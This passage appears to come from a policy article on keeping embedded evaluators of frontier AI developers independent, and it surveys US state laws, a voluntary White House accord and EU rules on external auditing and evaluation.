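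Capture is harder to prevent. Evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may come to see problems as the staff do, or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators, making them wait before they can work for a company they assessed, and having colleagues outside the company review their findings.

Few people are qualified to do the work, and some of the remedies for capture make that shortage worse. Suppose six developers each host four evaluators, for a total of 24. If the evaluators swap companies every year, 24 are still enough, but each takes knowledge of one developer's secrets to a competitor. If they instead have to spend a year away from all developers between postings, the system needs 48. Waiting periods also make the job less attractive to specialists. Outside review of the findings costs less and is probably the best place to start, though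 the reviewers would see only what the embedded team chose to record.

Charnock and colleagues expect demand for the work to attract more evaluators over time. That seems likely if developers commit to long contracts, and much less likely if they offer occasional visits of a few days.

### What the law requires

Much of this outside access still depends on developers' consent. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

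Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. Those rules require a developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A compliance audit won't necessarily include a new test of a model. Because the developer hires the auditor, there is also the same problem of dependence as in financial auditing.

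California's SB 53 relies more on developers' own assessments. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evidence from embedded evaluators could make these summaries more reliable. The state's planned registry of AI auditors could make them easier to find and compare, but by itself it wouldn't give them access to developers' systems.

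In the European Union, developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to investigate serious risks across the EU or to judge compliance when the information from the developer isn't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and they don't depend on the developer choosing or paying the evaluator.
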